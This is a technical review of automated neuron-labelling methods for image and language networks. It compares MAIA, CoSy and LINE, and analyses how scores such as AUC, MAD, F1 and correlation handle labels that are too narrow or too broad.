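A good label leads to a high average activation on the positive images and a low one on the neutral images. On the positive images, MAIA's labels produced higher averages than MILAN's in all three networks, and often came close to the experts'. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers put the activations on a common scale, so it did not depend on a few neurons with unusually large values.

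The averages hide large differences between layers. In this table, each cell gives the average activation on positive images and then on neutral ones:

| Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, all layers | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| ResNet-152, first block | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| ResNet-152, last block | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |
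| CLIP, all layers | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |
| CLIP, first block | 1.92 / 2.16 | 2.10 / 2.07 | 1.65 / 2.15 |
| CLIP, last block | 3.56 / 1.30 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.92 / 1.29 |

In the last blocks, MAIA's labels separate the two sets of images well, and clearly better than MILAN's do. In the first blocks, no method's labels separate them by much, and images that fit the experts' labels activate the neurons less than unrelated images do. The expert figures for the first blocks come from only a handful of neurons, but MAIA's and MILAN's come from 10 to 15 and show much the same result. The researchers sampled more neurons from the later layers, where features are easier to interpret, which raises the overall averages.

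The researchers point out that this test mainly ranks labelling methods against each other. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and to dogs, and MAIA labels it "trains". If one of the other labels mentions dogs, the pool contains prompts for dogs. GPT-4 may then choose a dog picture as a neutral image for "trains", and its high activation shows that the label is incomplete. If all three labels mention only trains, the pool probably contains no dogs, and all three look complete. The difficulty of the test for one label therefore depends on what the other labels mention.

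The neutral prompts are unrelated to the label, so they rarely reveal that a label is slightly too broad, just as random excerpts rarely did for GPT-2's labels. "Masks" scores lower than "Venetian masks" only if the pool contains other kinds of mask that leave the neuron inactive and GPT-4 picks them as positive examples. MAIA's higher scores than MILAN's on this test are good evidence that experimenting helps, but they don't justify accepting a particular label. To do that, the test would need to require a minimum difference in activation between the positive and neutral images, and many of the first-block labels would not meet it.

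### Synthetic neurons with known labels

To compare labels with a known answer, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons. Each combines an object detector, which searches an image for a concept named in text, with a second model that outlines what the detector finds. The detector's confidence serves as the activation. The concepts come from the human descriptions of real neurons that Hernandez and colleagues collected for MILAN.

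Some of the synthetic neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Either-or neurons respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments. Conditional neurons respond to one concept only when another is present, for example to a dog only if the picture also contains a leash. MAIA examines all three kinds with the same tools it uses on real neurons.

Experiments should help with labelling conditional neurons. Every top-activating image for the dog-and-leash neuron contains both a dog and a leash, but the highlighted region is the dog, so a system that captions these images could easily answer "dog". An agent that generates an image of a dog without a leash would find the neuron inactive and could correct the label. For an either-or neuron, the agent has to find both concepts.

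The researchers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The judges saw the correct label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. For the label "tail", for example, they chose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of trials, the experts' to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to the experts' in 53%.

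The result against MILAN is convincing, but the result against the experts is best read as a tie. Although the published margin of error is ±0.001, the experts labelled about 21 synthetic neurons. With ten judges for each neuron, the margin would ordinarily be about ±0.07, even if every judgement were independent. The 0.83 also comes from this smaller group of neurons, so it is not directly comparable with MAIA's 0.73.

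A forced choice also doesn't let the judge reject both descriptions. A judge who knows the answer is "dog, if there is a leash" may prefer "dogs" to "animals", although "dogs" leaves out the condition. The figures therefore show how MAIA ranks among the methods, but not what share of its labels were correct. That share could have been measured on the synthetic neurons, since their correct labels are known.

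The synthetic neurons are also simpler than real ones. The researchers could include only concepts that the detector finds reliably, which rules out neurons that respond to edges or to visual patterns with no everyday name, such as the wheel-and-spoke arrangement that flower petals share with bicycle tyres. MAIA's success on the synthetic neurons suggests that it can find a simple rule when one exists, but not that most real neurons follow one.

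### What each tool contributes

The researchers repeated the prediction test on the expert-labelled neurons with parts of MAIA's toolkit removed. MAIA did worse without generated images, and also without top-activating ones. It did best when it started with real images and tested its hypotheses on synthetic ones. This matches the bow-tie example, where MAIA formed hypotheses from photographs and used edited images to choose between them.

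Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 raised the average activation on positive images from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP. For DINO it fell slightly, from 1.98 to 1.88. Rott Shaham and colleagues took the overall improvement as a sign that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them. Part of the gain may have another cause, because DALL-E 3 also generated the images for the prediction test. An agent that experimented with DALL-E 3 had therefore already seen how the neuron reacted to that generator's style.

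### Using MAIA's verdicts to repair a classifier

The most practical evidence for MAIA comes from a task in which a wrong verdict has consequences. The researchers used Spawrious, a dataset of generated images of four dog breeds. Each breed tends to appear against one type of background, such as snow or jungle, in the training images, but the pairings change in the test images. A classifier that has learned to recognise snow instead of a breed therefore does badly on the test.

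The researchers trained a network on these images and took the 50 most informative neurons of its last layer. MAIA tested each neuron with different breeds and backgrounds, judged whether it responded to a single breed regardless of background, and kept 22 neurons. They then trained a simple classifier on those 22 neurons alone, still using the images with misleading backgrounds.

| Neurons used | Test accuracy |
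|---|---|
| All 512 (original network) | 73.1% |
| The 50 candidates | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50, at random | 70.5% |
| 23 chosen with MILAN | 78.6% |
| 23 chosen by GPT-4V from fixed example images | 69.0% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

GPT-4V, the model that runs MAIA, chose neurons no better than chance without experiments, so the improvement came from MAIA's tests and not from GPT-4V's general knowledge of dogs and backgrounds. A statistical method with access to a small set of images without the misleading link reached 86.5 per cent with 22 neurons. MAIA came close to that without such images.

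The task suited MAIA. An earlier version of Stable Diffusion had generated the Spawrious images, so MAIA's test images looked much like the network's training images. MAIA also only had to answer a yes-or-no question about each neuron, which is easier than accurately describing what the neuron responds to.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also asked MAIA to find pictures that an image classifier was likely to get wrong. MIT CSAIL reports that, for the class "labrador retriever", MAIA found that the classifier tended to misclassify black labradors. The researchers describe this work as exploratory and say that it finds only broad categories of failure.

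### Confirmation bias

MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its first hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a neuron responds to bow ties, MAIA may report bow ties in an ambiguous picture, or may generate only pictures that contain them. The main countermeasure is the second copy of GPT-4V, which describes the highlighted regions without being given MAIA's hypothesis. MAIA's instructions also require it to summarise each result independently of its earlier hypotheses.

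The blind description guards against misreading a picture but doesn't affect which pictures MAIA generates. If MAIA never generates a long necktie, neutral descriptions of twenty bow ties will not reveal that the neuron responds to both. MAIA also decides when to ask for a blind description, and the researchers saw it do so mainly when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. But confirmation bias is most dangerous when the first hypothesis seems to be working. A blind description after every experiment would cover those cases too, but would require more calls to GPT-4V.

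### Conclusions from too few images

In one run, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any of the top-activating photographs did. It treated the picture as typical, stopped experimenting and gave a label that fitted little else. A very high activation from one picture shows only that something in it activates the neuron, but is easily mistaken for strong evidence for a label.

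As a countermeasure, the instructions require MAIA to prove a hypothesis in several experiments before answering and to repeat an experiment when the result is unclear. If the activations are below a threshold taken from the top-activating images, the log can also include a reminder to continue. That reminder would not have helped with the underwater picture, because its activation was higher than those of the photographs.

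MAIA is also instructed to change its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than in previous experiments, which may make this error more likely. For example, if its current label is "ties" and a picture of a long necktie leaves the neuron inactive, MAIA has a reason to narrow the label to "bow ties". But under this instruction it should keep "ties", because the activation is low.

### Edits that go wrong

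Instruct-Pix2Pix sometimes fails to remove an object, removes the wrong one, or changes far more of the picture than MAIA's instruction specified. It has particular trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. Stable Diffusion often ignores negative prompts, so "a flagpole without a flag" may produce an image with a flag. It can also apply a colour or texture to the wrong object.

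MAIA can mistake a failed edit for a real result. If the image editor is told to remove a bow tie but leaves it in, the activation stays high. MAIA may then conclude that the neuron does not need the bow tie, even though the experiment never tested this. If the editor replaces the whole picture, any of the changes could have caused a fall in activation.

The researchers therefore tell MAIA to phrase edits positively, for example "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" instead of "remove the bowtie". This reduces the failures but does not eliminate them. DALL-E 3 follows prompts more reliably, but its cost and usage limits at the time of the paper made it hard to use at scale. The blind descriptions can also reveal failed edits, such as a bow tie that remains on a neck meant to be bare. An edit counts as a causal test only if someone or something confirms that the picture changed as intended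 before the activations are compared.

### When the agent stops

MAIA decides when a label is finished. Its instructions are to continue until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses, and to answer only when it is confident. They set no minimum for the number of images, the difference in activation or the score on images MAIA has not seen. Later systems such as LINE fix the number of rounds instead. The prediction test compared methods after MAIA had finished, so labels that did badly on it were not revised.

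Letting the agent decide when to stop means it can give hard neurons more attention than easy ones, as the human experts did. But confirmation bias then affects the decision to stop as well as the label. If the agent accepts a label too early, it stops testing, and nothing in the procedure catches the mistake. This is one reason Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA still needs human supervision. They also warn that MAIA's failure to find a problem is not evidence that there is none.

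The instructions for the dog-breed task were much stricter. To count as selective, a neuron had to activate for a single breed across many settings and for no other breed, even weakly. MAIA had to run more experiments if it saw any sign of activation outside that breed, and reject the neuron when in doubt. Similar rules could apply to labels written in ordinary words. A label would be accepted only if pictures that fit it activated the neuron in varied settings and pictures that nearly fit it did not, and a doubtful label would count as unproven.

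### MAIA with open models

MAIA originally depended on GPT-4V, which only OpenAI could run or change. When Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced it with freely available models, MAIA performed significantly worse, as open models had in *FIND*. Early trials suggested that training these models further on the task could narrow the gap.

*AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts, adapting it to open models that researchers can run on their own computers. It shortens the instructions because these models can take in less text at once. The agent may try only one to three prompts or edits in each program, and its editing tool also accepts existing images, so it can test a change on a real photograph. It can still stop as soon as it is confident, but it must give an answer after 25 rounds. This limit keeps a weaker model from experimenting indefinitely, but a run can end with a label in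 which the agent has no confidence.

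## CoSy and the two sanity checks: which scores can catch a wrong label

In the test of MAIA's labels, a label's score depended on which other labels had prompts in the pool. *CoSy*, by Kopf and colleagues, avoids this by comparing every label with the same control images, so it can score labels from different methods on one scale. Labelling papers still used its two scores, AUC and MAD, in 2026. But a year after *CoSy*'s release, Oikarinen and colleagues found that both scores barely change when a label is far too narrow.

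### How CoSy scores a label

Suppose a method has labelled a neuron "coffee mug". CoSy puts the label into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of coffee mug", and generates 50 images with Stable Diffusion XL. It then runs these images through the network, along with a control set of real photographs. For a network trained on ImageNet, the control set is the dataset's validation images, which cover all 1,000 classes evenly. If the neuron outputs a grid of numbers for each image, CoSy averages the grid into one number.

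CoSy computes AUC and MAD from these activations, treating every photograph as a control. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values hardly change it. MAD also reflects the size of the gap in activations, but it has no upper limit and its scale varies between networks. In one check, correct labels had an average MAD of 6.5 on one network and 13.1 on another, so a single MAD threshold could not work for both.

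### Checks on the generated images

Kopf and colleagues first checked whether the generated images resembled real ones. For 50 ImageNet classes, they tried five prompts with two generators and used CLIP to measure how similar the results were to photographs of the same class. The "close up" prompt with Stable Diffusion XL had the highest similarity, 0.72, compared with 0.64 for "a painting of". For Places365, a dataset of scenes, a plain "photo of" worked better than a close-up, so the best prompt depends on the kind of image the network was built for.

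CoSy next tested output neurons, each of which stands for a known class. In four networks, these neurons responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to photographs of their class, but the difference was small compared with the variation between classes. The correct label had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99. Names of random classes had an average AUC between 0.44 and 0.49 and a MAD close to zero.

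The random seed made little difference to the AUC. Over ten seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.0002 for five of the six classes and 0.004 for "beer bottle".

These checks show that CoSy can distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, which is fairly easy because a random class name for a coffee-mug neuron is likely to be something like "leatherback turtle". The checks did not include nearly correct labels, such as "cup" or "blue coffee mug", although labelling methods often make such mistakes.

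### The ranking of labelling methods in 2024

The researchers then compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and a third method, INVERT, on 50 random neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. INVERT searches a labelled dataset for the concept with the highest AUC. Each cell gives the AUC and then the MAD:

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
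| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

The order of the top two methods depends on the score. INVERT has the higher AUC in four networks, as expected, since it selects its labels by AUC, while CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD in five.

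MILAN scored lowest in every comparison, often close to chance. It produced labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to draw. Kopf and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the low scores, but also argue that a label should be easy for people to understand. That criticism is fair for "nothing", but "white areas" is clear and could be right for a neuron in an early layer, so a low score for it may reflect a failure of the generator.

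In ResNet-18, scores generally fell towards the earlier layers. A fourth method, FALCON, scored about 0.5 on AUC there, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. FALCON normally labels only neurons that pass its own explainability test, which the researchers switched off to get a random sample. With the test on, only 27 neurons remained across three layers, and FALCON still scored lower on them than INVERT and CLIP-Dissect.

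### A dog neuron with three labels

A small example shows what the scores can miss. In a set of 10,000 photographs, 400 show animals. Of these, 100 show dogs, and five of the dogs are dalmatians. A neuron has an activation of 1 on every dog photograph and 0 on all the others. The correct label is "dog", while "animal" is too broad and "dalmatian" too narrow.

| Label | Photographs that fit | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC | Correlation |
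|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| animal | 400 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.49 |
| dalmatian | 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.22 |

As in Huang and colleagues' audit, recall is the share of photographs activating the neuron that fit the label, and precision is the share of photographs fitting the label that activate the neuron. These definitions treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's behaviour. Other papers treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Zhou and colleagues showed raters the images that activated a neuron most, asked whether the label fitted, and called the result precision. In the table this figure is recall, and "animal" scores 1.0 on it. Readers comparing "precision" across papers therefore need to check which photographs are in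 the denominator.

The AUC has the opposite weakness. For a neuron that is either on or off,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_{\mathrm{fit}} - p_{\mathrm{rest}}}{2}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{fit}}$ is the share of fitting photographs that make the neuron fire and $p_{\mathrm{rest}}$ is the same share among all the others. For "animal", $p_{\mathrm{fit}}$ is only 0.25, and the AUC falls to 0.625. For "dalmatian", all five fitting photographs make the neuron fire. The label misses 95 dogs, but these are mixed in with 9,900 photographs on which the neuron is silent, so $p_{\mathrm{rest}}$ is less than 0.01 and the AUC is 0.995. Without the division by the standard deviation, MAD is simply $p_{\mathrm{fit}} - p_{\mathrm{rest}}$. It is 0.25 for "animal" and 0.99 for "dalmatian", so it has the same blind spot.

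CoSy's procedure removes even the small difference between 1.000 and 0.995, because its standard control set includes photographs of the correct class, here the 100 dogs. If the neuron fires on every generated dog and every generated dalmatian, both labels get an AUC of exactly 0.995 and a MAD of about 9.9, however many pictures are generated.

### The Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test

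Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of example into a general test of scores. They noticed that evaluations which look very different mostly compare two lists of numbers. The first list, $a$, holds the neuron's activation on each input, and the second, $c$, records whether each input fits the label. The values in $c$ may come from a labelled dataset, human raters, a model's predictions or the prompts used to generate images. Describing 19 evaluation methods this way let the researchers compare 18 scores on the same neurons and inputs.

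Both tests start with the correct marks and damage them at random. The Missing Labels Test imitates a label that is too narrow by removing each mark with a probability of one half:

$$c^-_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{with probability } 1/2 \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1/2 \end{cases}$$

The Extra Labels Test simulates a label that is too broad. It keeps every existing mark and gives each input that doesn't fit a probability $|c|/(n-|c|)$ of being marked too, where $|c|$ is the number of existing marks and $n$ the number of inputs. On average this doubles the number of marks. For the dog neuron, the first test leaves about 50 of the 100 dog photographs marked, while the second keeps all 100 marks and adds marks to about 1 per cent of the other 9,900 photographs, for a total of about 200.

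A sound score should fall both times, because the damaged marks describe the neuron less well than the originals. How far it falls doesn't matter, as long as the drop is more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each score, the researchers report the percentage of neurons on which it fell. To pass, a score had to exceed 90 per cent on both tests, with real neurons and with simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. The real neurons came from eight settings, including image classifiers, detectors of bird features and the output layers of two GPT-2 models. Averaged over those settings, the results were:

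| Score | Fell with missing marks | Fell with extra marks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| AUC as CoSy uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| AUC for predicting firing from the label | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Correlation on top-activating and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
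| Correlation of ranks (Spearman) | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over every cut-off for counting an input as fitting the label. Cosine similarity is calculated like correlation, but without first subtracting the averages.

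A result near 50 per cent means that the score changed more or less at random. Removing half the marks leaves precision unchanged on average, so precision rises about as often as it falls. Recall never fell when marks were added, because extra marks can't reduce the number of firing inputs marked as fitting the label.

The same correlation passes when it is computed over all inputs but fails on a mixture of top-activating and random ones, the shortcut used to score GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons. It fails because the random inputs often include no near miss, as in Huang and colleagues' calculation for those labels. With 25 photographs that make the neuron fire and 25 random ones, the label "animal" would get a perfect correlation in 47 per cent of samples ($0.97^{25}$), because none of the random photographs would show an animal other than a dog.

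### Why rare firing matters

Most of the failures have a common cause: the concept is rare in the data. Let $\gamma$ be the share of inputs on which an ideal neuron fires. When half the marks disappear, CoSy's AUC falls by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)} \approx \frac{\gamma}{4}$$

while F1 always falls by one third. The dog neuron fires on 1 per cent of the photographs, so its AUC would fall by 0.0025, which just counts as a drop. If the neuron fired on one photograph in a thousand, the AUC would fall by only 0.00025. Among the simulated neurons, this AUC passed at firing rates of a half, a tenth and a hundredth, and failed at a thousandth and below. Training pushes sparse-autoencoder features to be inactive on most inputs, so the AUC is least informative for just the units that researchers now label most often.

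Errors in real labels may not be random. "Dalmatian", for example, leaves out particular dogs, which may look different to the neuron. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on an image classifier, using real sub-categories and super-categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. F1 and the full correlation passed again. Recall still never fell when a broader category replaced the label, and CoSy's AUC fell for only 54 per cent of neurons when a narrower one did.

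Passing the tests is a minimum requirement, and a score that does well on average can do badly in some settings. On the output neurons of one scene classifier, F1 fell for only 57 per cent of neurons when marks were missing. The same figure for the full correlation stayed above 97 per cent in all eight settings. Adding 1 to every activation in a bird classifier does not change what its neurons respond to, but it cut cosine similarity's result on a test of picking the correct labels from 0.90 to 0.04. The other scores did not change.

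### Finding the correct label among wrong ones

That test measures how useful a score is for choosing a label. Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons with a known concept, scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label, and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. A result of 1 means every correct pairing scored higher than every wrong one. Averaged over all settings, the results were 0.88 for the full correlation, 0.84 for AUPRC, 0.81 for F1, 0.76 for CoSy's AUC, 0.70 for MAD, and 0.66 for the correlation on top-activating and random inputs.

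The choice of candidate labels matters more than the averages suggest. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as candidates, almost every score did well, and MAD reached 0.999. The researchers then added about 400 broader categories, such as a superclass that contains several breeds, along with neurons that respond to them. MAD fell to 0.19 and recall to 0.08, while the correlation fell only to 0.94. CoSy's AUC stayed higher than MAD, at 0.81, probably because even a tiny advantage is enough to put the correct label first when the marks are perfect. The marks are not perfect with generated pictures, and for "beer bottle", changing only the seed moved the AUC by almost 0.005, the difference between "dog" and "dalmatian".

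Most of these neurons are output neurons, whose correct labels are known in advance. Neurons in the middle of a network may behave differently, so the exact ranking of the scores is less certain than the results of the two tests.

### What top-activating images leave out

The dog neuron is either on or off, so its firing images are easy to define. Real neurons have a range of activations, and a check of the "firing" images usually covers only the images with the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much such a check leaves out. They set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. They then added up the changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

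The 15 top-activating images, which are all that MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26 per cent of a neuron's total effect. The top 100, which CLIP-Dissect relies on, accounted for 1.5 per cent, and the top tenth of all images for 31 per cent. Fifteen images are far too few to represent the neuron, though it makes sense to start with them because each had about nine times the effect of an average image.

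A neuron's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One ResNet-50 neuron activated strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. A rater who saw only the images that activated it most would give the label "snow and skiing" the top score.

Human studies look only at top-activating images mainly because of cost. To measure recall for the dog neuron, raters need to see 100 photographs. To measure F1, they would also need to find the other 300 animals among 9,900 photographs, most of which show nothing relevant. A study could keep the cost down without favouring broad labels by showing raters a disproportionate share of firing images and weighting their answers to correct for it.

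### What generated images add

Generated images can be used to test labels for things that are rare or missing in the dataset. The 10,000 photographs contain only five dalmatians, too few to estimate reliably how the neuron responds to them, but a generator can produce 50 or 500. Generated images can also be used to test free-text labels that no dataset has annotations for.

Generated images can also separate things that usually appear together, as MAIA's edits did for the bow-tie neuron. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) describes a neuron that responds to cartons but may be labelled "cat", because cats often sit in cartons in its top-activating photographs. Raters shown those photographs might well accept the label. An image generator prompted for a cat will mostly produce cats without cartons, so the neuron will stay inactive and the AUC will be low.

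### What generated images cost

However, the image generator can add things that the label doesn't mention. Bouanani and colleagues' other example is a neuron that responds to spiderwebs but is labelled "spider". If the generator tends to draw spiders in their webs, the neuron will fire on most of the pictures and the wrong label will get a high score.

The scores of broad labels depend even more on what the generator tends to draw. In CoSy's set-up, if a share $s$ of the pictures generated for "animal" show a dog, that label gets an AUC of $0.495 + 0.5s$ for the dog neuron. The same neuron and label therefore get an AUC of 0.62 if a quarter of the generated animals are dogs, as in the photographs, and 0.895 if four out of five are.

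Generated pictures of a class also tend to be more uniform than photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures from several generators. A classifier trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, CoSy's generator, recognised 83 per cent of new generated pictures but only 31 per cent of real ones. With pictures from the newer model Qwen, the figures were 98 and 10 per cent, so a newer generator is not necessarily a better source of test images. These results concern training, and CoSy found that output neurons respond to generated pictures much as they do to photographs. But the training results suggest that a generator draws the typical version of a concept, in which case a neuron that responds only to typical dogs could be mistaken for one that responds to all dogs.

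CoSy in effect marks the generated pictures as fitting the label and all control photographs as not fitting, including the 100 that show dogs. AUC and MAD change little when some fitting photographs are marked as not fitting, which makes them a natural choice for CoSy but also means they cannot detect a label that is too narrow.

Replacing AUC with F1 would not solve the problem. With 50 generated dogs and the 10,000 photographs as controls, the neuron fires on 150 images, of which only 50 are marked. Recall is one third, and both the correct label and "Dalmatian" get an F1 of 0.5. To tell the two labels apart, someone has to check what the real photographs show.

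### Combining generated and real images

One solution is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, which Oikarinen and colleagues recommend and Huang and colleagues had already done for text. The neuron fires on every generated dalmatian, but only five of the 100 photographs that activate it show dalmatians, so the label "dalmatian" correctly gets a low F1 of 0.10. The F1 for "animal" still depends on the generator. It is 0.40 if a quarter of the generated animals are dogs, but 0.89 if four fifths are. To catch a label that is too broad, the tester therefore also has to request near misses by name, such as cats and horses.

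Another option is the harmonic mean of the two directions of AUC. It is 1.0 for "dog", 0.76 for "animal" and 0.69 for "dalmatian", and it passes both tests on the simulated neurons. When marks were missing, it dropped for 89 per cent of hidden neurons in a ResNet-50, just short of the threshold.

A third approach has a model mark every real photograph. Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, to estimate how likely each photograph is to show the concept, and correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. This makes the full correlation, the best score in both of Oikarinen and colleagues' comparisons, practical to use, but it adds the marking model's errors. In the test with broader categories, the correlation's result for picking out correct labels was 0.94 with marks from the dataset and 0.70 with marks from SigLIP.

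Papers from 2026 differ in how far they follow this advice. Bouanani and colleagues report the AUC on generated images and a SigLIP correlation on real ones. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) measures average activation on generated images and how well the label matches the real images that activate the feature most. The second measure can expose a label that is too narrow, but only if the images the label misses are among those top-activating images.

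The same labels can do very well on one kind of score and very badly on the other. The labels for a ResNet-50 in *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) had an average AUC of 0.97 on CoSy but a SigLIP correlation of only 0.08. Some of the gap may come from SigLIP's mistakes, and some from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. An AUC of 0.97 is compatible with either explanation, and also with labels that cover only a small part of what activates the neurons.

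## LINE and NeuronScope: repeated revision and where the score stops rising

LINE labels neurons in image networks, and NeuronScope labels them in language models. Both run for a set number of rounds, whereas MAIA determines when a label is finished. Both papers report that the score rises at first and then levels off, and the NeuronScope paper treats this as evidence that five rounds are enough.

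### How LINE searches for a label

LINE needs a neuron's activations but not the network's weights. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts and asks Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, what to try next:

1. LINE runs 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network and ranks the class names by the neuron's average activation. The five best names and five random ones go on the scoreboard.
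2. Stable Diffusion XL draws five images for each of these names. The neuron's average activation on them becomes the name's score.
3. Llama reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words. The concept has to relate to the highest-scoring ones and must not repeat Llama's earlier proposals.
4. The generator draws five images of the new concept, with random camera angles and lighting, and LINE scores it in the same way.
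5. After ten rounds of steps 3 and 4, Llama sees the three best concepts and proposes one that names what they share. LINE scores this summary too.
6. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

For concept $t$ with images $x_1, \dots, x_5$, the score is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} a(x_i)$$

Zaigrajew and colleagues preferred this average to AUC because AUC often reaches its maximum, where it can't distinguish a good label from a better one. However, a concept can score highest on the average because it activates the neuron very strongly, even if it is only one of several concepts that do so. A run takes six to nine minutes per neuron, and generating the images takes 88 per cent of the computing time.

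### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

The team published a full run for neuron 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. On the starting scoreboard, "pool table" had 0.88, "dumbbell" 0.72, "barbell" 0.62 and "parallel bars" 0.35. The other six names, which included "beer glass" and "leaf beetle", had 0.27 or less. The run then went as follows:

| Round | Proposed concept | Score | Best so far |
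|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 | 1.46 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 | 1.46 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 | 1.46 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 | 1.46 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 | 1.46 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 | 1.46 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 | 1.46 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 | 1.46 |

In round 3, Llama's output linked the three best names to exercise equipment and identified weights as their common feature. "Weightlifting" is not an ImageNet class, so LINE could not have found it by ranking the class names.

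The best score stayed the same for the rest of the run, but the later rounds were a poor test of "weightlifting". Rounds 8 and 9 repeated names from the starting scoreboard, as round 1 had done, because the list of forbidden concepts contains only Llama's own earlier proposals. LINE always draws the same images for the same concept, so these three rounds only reproduced existing scores. "Weighted axis" may have scored low because it is hard for the generator to draw.

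In round 2, Llama proposed "flat surface" to try to build on "pool table". Once "weightlifting" had the highest score, every proposal before the summary was about bars, weights or iron, although "pool table" remained the second-best concept. The neuron may respond to pool tables as a separate meaning, or to something that gyms and games rooms have in common, such as the lighting. An image of an empty gym would have been a useful test. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE can get stuck on the highest-scoring line of ideas and miss a neuron's other meanings. They also say that "table-based exercise" captures the neuron's broader meaning, but it scored less than half as high as "weightlifting" and lower than "pool table".

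### What revision gained

Llama's proposals supplied the final label for 25 per cent of neurons on average. For the other 75 per cent, the winner was a class name from the starting scoreboard. The team also scored a version of LINE that stops before the first round and returns the best starting name. These are averages over six networks, with 100 neurons in each:

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
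|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| LINE, best starting name | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with another image generator | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE, three best concepts together | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |

About half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect on AUC was there before any revision. A likely reason is that LINE picks the best name using generated images, as CoSy does when it computes the AUC. The class names alone don't explain the early lead, because INVERT chose from the same names and had an AUC of 0.82.

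Revision helped more when the starting names were worse. When only a tenth of the class names were available, Llama supplied up to 58 per cent of the final labels, and the AUC fell by at most 0.06.

### An AUC of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.05

LINE's correlation is 0.047, which the paper prints as 0.47 because it uses units of one tenth. Another entry in the same units is 1.11, which would be impossible as an unscaled correlation because correlations cannot exceed 1. At 0.047, a typical label accounts for only about 0.2 per cent (0.047 squared) of the variation in a neuron's activation across the dataset.

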